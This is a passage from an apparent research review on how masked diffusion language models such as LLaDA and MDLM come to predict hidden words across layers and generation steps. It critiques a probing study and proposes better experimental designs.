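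The probe also had little training data. If the training passages had as many gaps as the test passages, they contained about 9,400 hidden words, or fewer than three for each possible answer. LLaDA's own output layer, which is also linear apart from a normalisation, recovers many more of the hidden words from the final layer. Even among words whose prediction settled between steps 5 and 9, a group with unusually low accuracy, the model's answer was right about 30% of the time. The probe's 15.5% accuracy therefore considerably understates how readable the words are.

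Always guessing the most common word would be right 3.76% of the time, but Lu gives no equivalent baseline for parts of speech or semantic classes. Those baselines could be high. In the amnesic experiments on BERT, which used twelve broad parts of speech, the most common class accounted for about 32% of the words, and Lu's groups are coarser because they merge the function words. If the largest group made up 40% of the words, a score of 60% would be a real but modest improvement.

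The curves also cover more than masked positions, because the model fills in the masks as the run proceeds while the probes keep reading vectors at the same positions. By the end, the probes are reading vectors at visible words that the model generated, but the labels still come from the original text. If the model has written "shoes" where the original had "book", the exact-word probe can only be right by luck, but the part-of-speech probe can still correctly predict "noun".

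Even with fair baselines and permanently masked positions, the first step's output would not show whether LLaDA identified the category before the word, because the vectors have already passed through all 32 layers by then. LLaDA could have identified the category in layer 10 and the word in layer 26, or both at once, and the final layer might look the same.

### Which words settle first

Lu also recorded when each prediction settled, meaning the earliest step after which the model's top guess for a position no longer changed. On average, numbers settled after 3.4 steps, nouns after 4.1, verbs after 4.5, function words after 4.9 and punctuation after 5.0. These differences are small in a run of 32 steps, but the order was the same in all three runs.

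LLaDA tends to fill in function words late, even though they suffered most when researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT. The erasure experiments hid only one word. In "Sarah bought [MASK] book", the visible words make a determiner likely, and there are few determiners to choose from. LLaDA has several gaps open at once. In "Sarah bought [MASK] [MASK]", the first gap could be "a" if the second is "book", or "some" or "new" if it is "shoes". Predicting a function word can therefore depend strongly on its category and also on neighbouring words that are still masked.

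A switch from "a" to "the" also counts as a change, although the category stays the same. The step after which the *category* of the top guess stops changing would be more informative. Finding it would require only the saved predictions and a tagger, not a probe.

Other studies of diffusion models agree with Lu only in part. Wang, Devasier and Li (2026), in *What Gets Unmasked First?*, had LLaDA turn lists of facts into sentences. On a scale from 0 for the first step to 1 for the last, it filled in entity names at 0.39 on average, function words at 0.58 and punctuation at 0.63. However, the prompt already contained the entities, so the model could largely copy them. Fine-tuning on the task also changed the order, moving full stops much earlier, so the order is evidently not a fixed property of masked diffusion.

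In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2 also produced numbers and proper nouns early. But punctuation came before ordinary nouns, and verbs and adjectives came after determiners. (The paper defines "step" in one place as a word's position within its block of text, so these averages may partly reflect word order.)

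Across layers, next-word models show roughly the opposite order. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) converted each layer's vectors into word predictions with a trained linear map. Function words and punctuation reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. But the early layers mostly predict common words whatever the context. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top predictions, compared with about a third of the final layer's. An early layer that predicts "the" by default will be right wherever the answer is "the". The two orders don't contradict each other, because Lu's measurements start after the last layer, when better predictions have mostly replaced these defaults.

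### Early and late layers

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers of three models: the next-word model Qwen2.5, LLaDA, and Dream-7B, which began as Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model. It measures the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in consecutive layers, where 1 means the direction did not change.

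In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers. It then declined, and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and neither did Dream, whose profile closely followed that of Qwen2.5. Diffusion training after next-word training therefore did not produce LLaDA's pattern. (LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their data and architecture, so the training task may not be the only cause.)

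The researchers then skipped the layers that changed the vectors least, never two in a row. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 83% to 97% of its original scores on four mathematics and programming tests, while Qwen2.5 kept 3% to 6%. Most of LLaDA's skipped layers were in its first half. These layers still contributed to its performance, since on one mathematics test LLaDA kept 94% of its score with eight non-adjacent layers skipped, but only 40% when the eight were allowed to be adjacent.

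Cosine similarity can't show that LLaDA's early layers do little linguistic processing. A similarity of 0.95 still allows a vector to turn by 18° in a single layer, and in BERT, probes could read part of speech from only 4 to 10 of the 768 dimensions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture how much information a vector contains. They also averaged over all tokens, so their results don't describe masked positions in particular.

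The large changes in the late layers do coincide with the appearance of the word. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, applied the output layers of four diffusion models to the vectors of earlier layers, at every step, and checked whether the top word matched the one that the model finally produced. In LLaDA the match appeared abruptly at layer 26. In MDLM, a model with only 12 layers, it grew gradually with both depth and step:

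| MDLM layer | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

These figures include positions that the model has already filled, which are easy to match. At positions that were still masked, the last layer's match rose from 3.6% to 53.1% over the run.

The abrupt change in LLaDA may make the word seem to emerge later than it does, because the model's output layer was trained only on the last layer's vectors. In MDLM, the plain version of the method never matched more than about 8% of the words, while a version that accounted for the masking rate reached 87%.

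### Measuring layers and steps together

Zhou and colleagues mapped words by layer and step, and Lu tracked categories by step in the last layer. Lu's curves combine how much the model can infer from the visible words with how much those words reveal. Measuring both words and categories in every layer, only at positions still masked, would separate the two.

Within the first step, the visible words stay the same from layer to layer. If a probe on one of these layers could predict a masked word's category better than the layer's own word guesses imply, that would fit the account in which the model identifies the category as a stage towards predicting the word. Probing each layer again at later steps would show whether the category becomes readable in earlier layers once neighbouring gaps are filled. Function words would be the best test, since the model seems to fill them in after their neighbours.

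The gaps still open at step 20 are presumably the hardest, so an average over them could fall even if every gap became clearer. A researcher could avoid this by keeping one word of a real text hidden and varying how many of the others are visible, which also keeps the model's own mistakes out of the context. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the masking rate in a similar way to judge text quality, but they measure how well the model restores the hidden words, not how readable those words' categories are.

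The vectors also change from step to step for reasons unrelated to any particular word. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream to estimate what share of the text was already filled in. The probes worked in every layer, at both masked and visible positions. Shifting the vectors in a late layer towards a more advanced stage of generation made the model more confident, although the text had not changed. Confidence can therefore rise during generation without better evidence about the word, and a category probe trained at one step may do badly at another just because the vectors have shifted.

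Later layers might also restore a category that an intervention erases. When Rulli and colleagues made the same kind of shift at layer 6, the later layers undid most of it.
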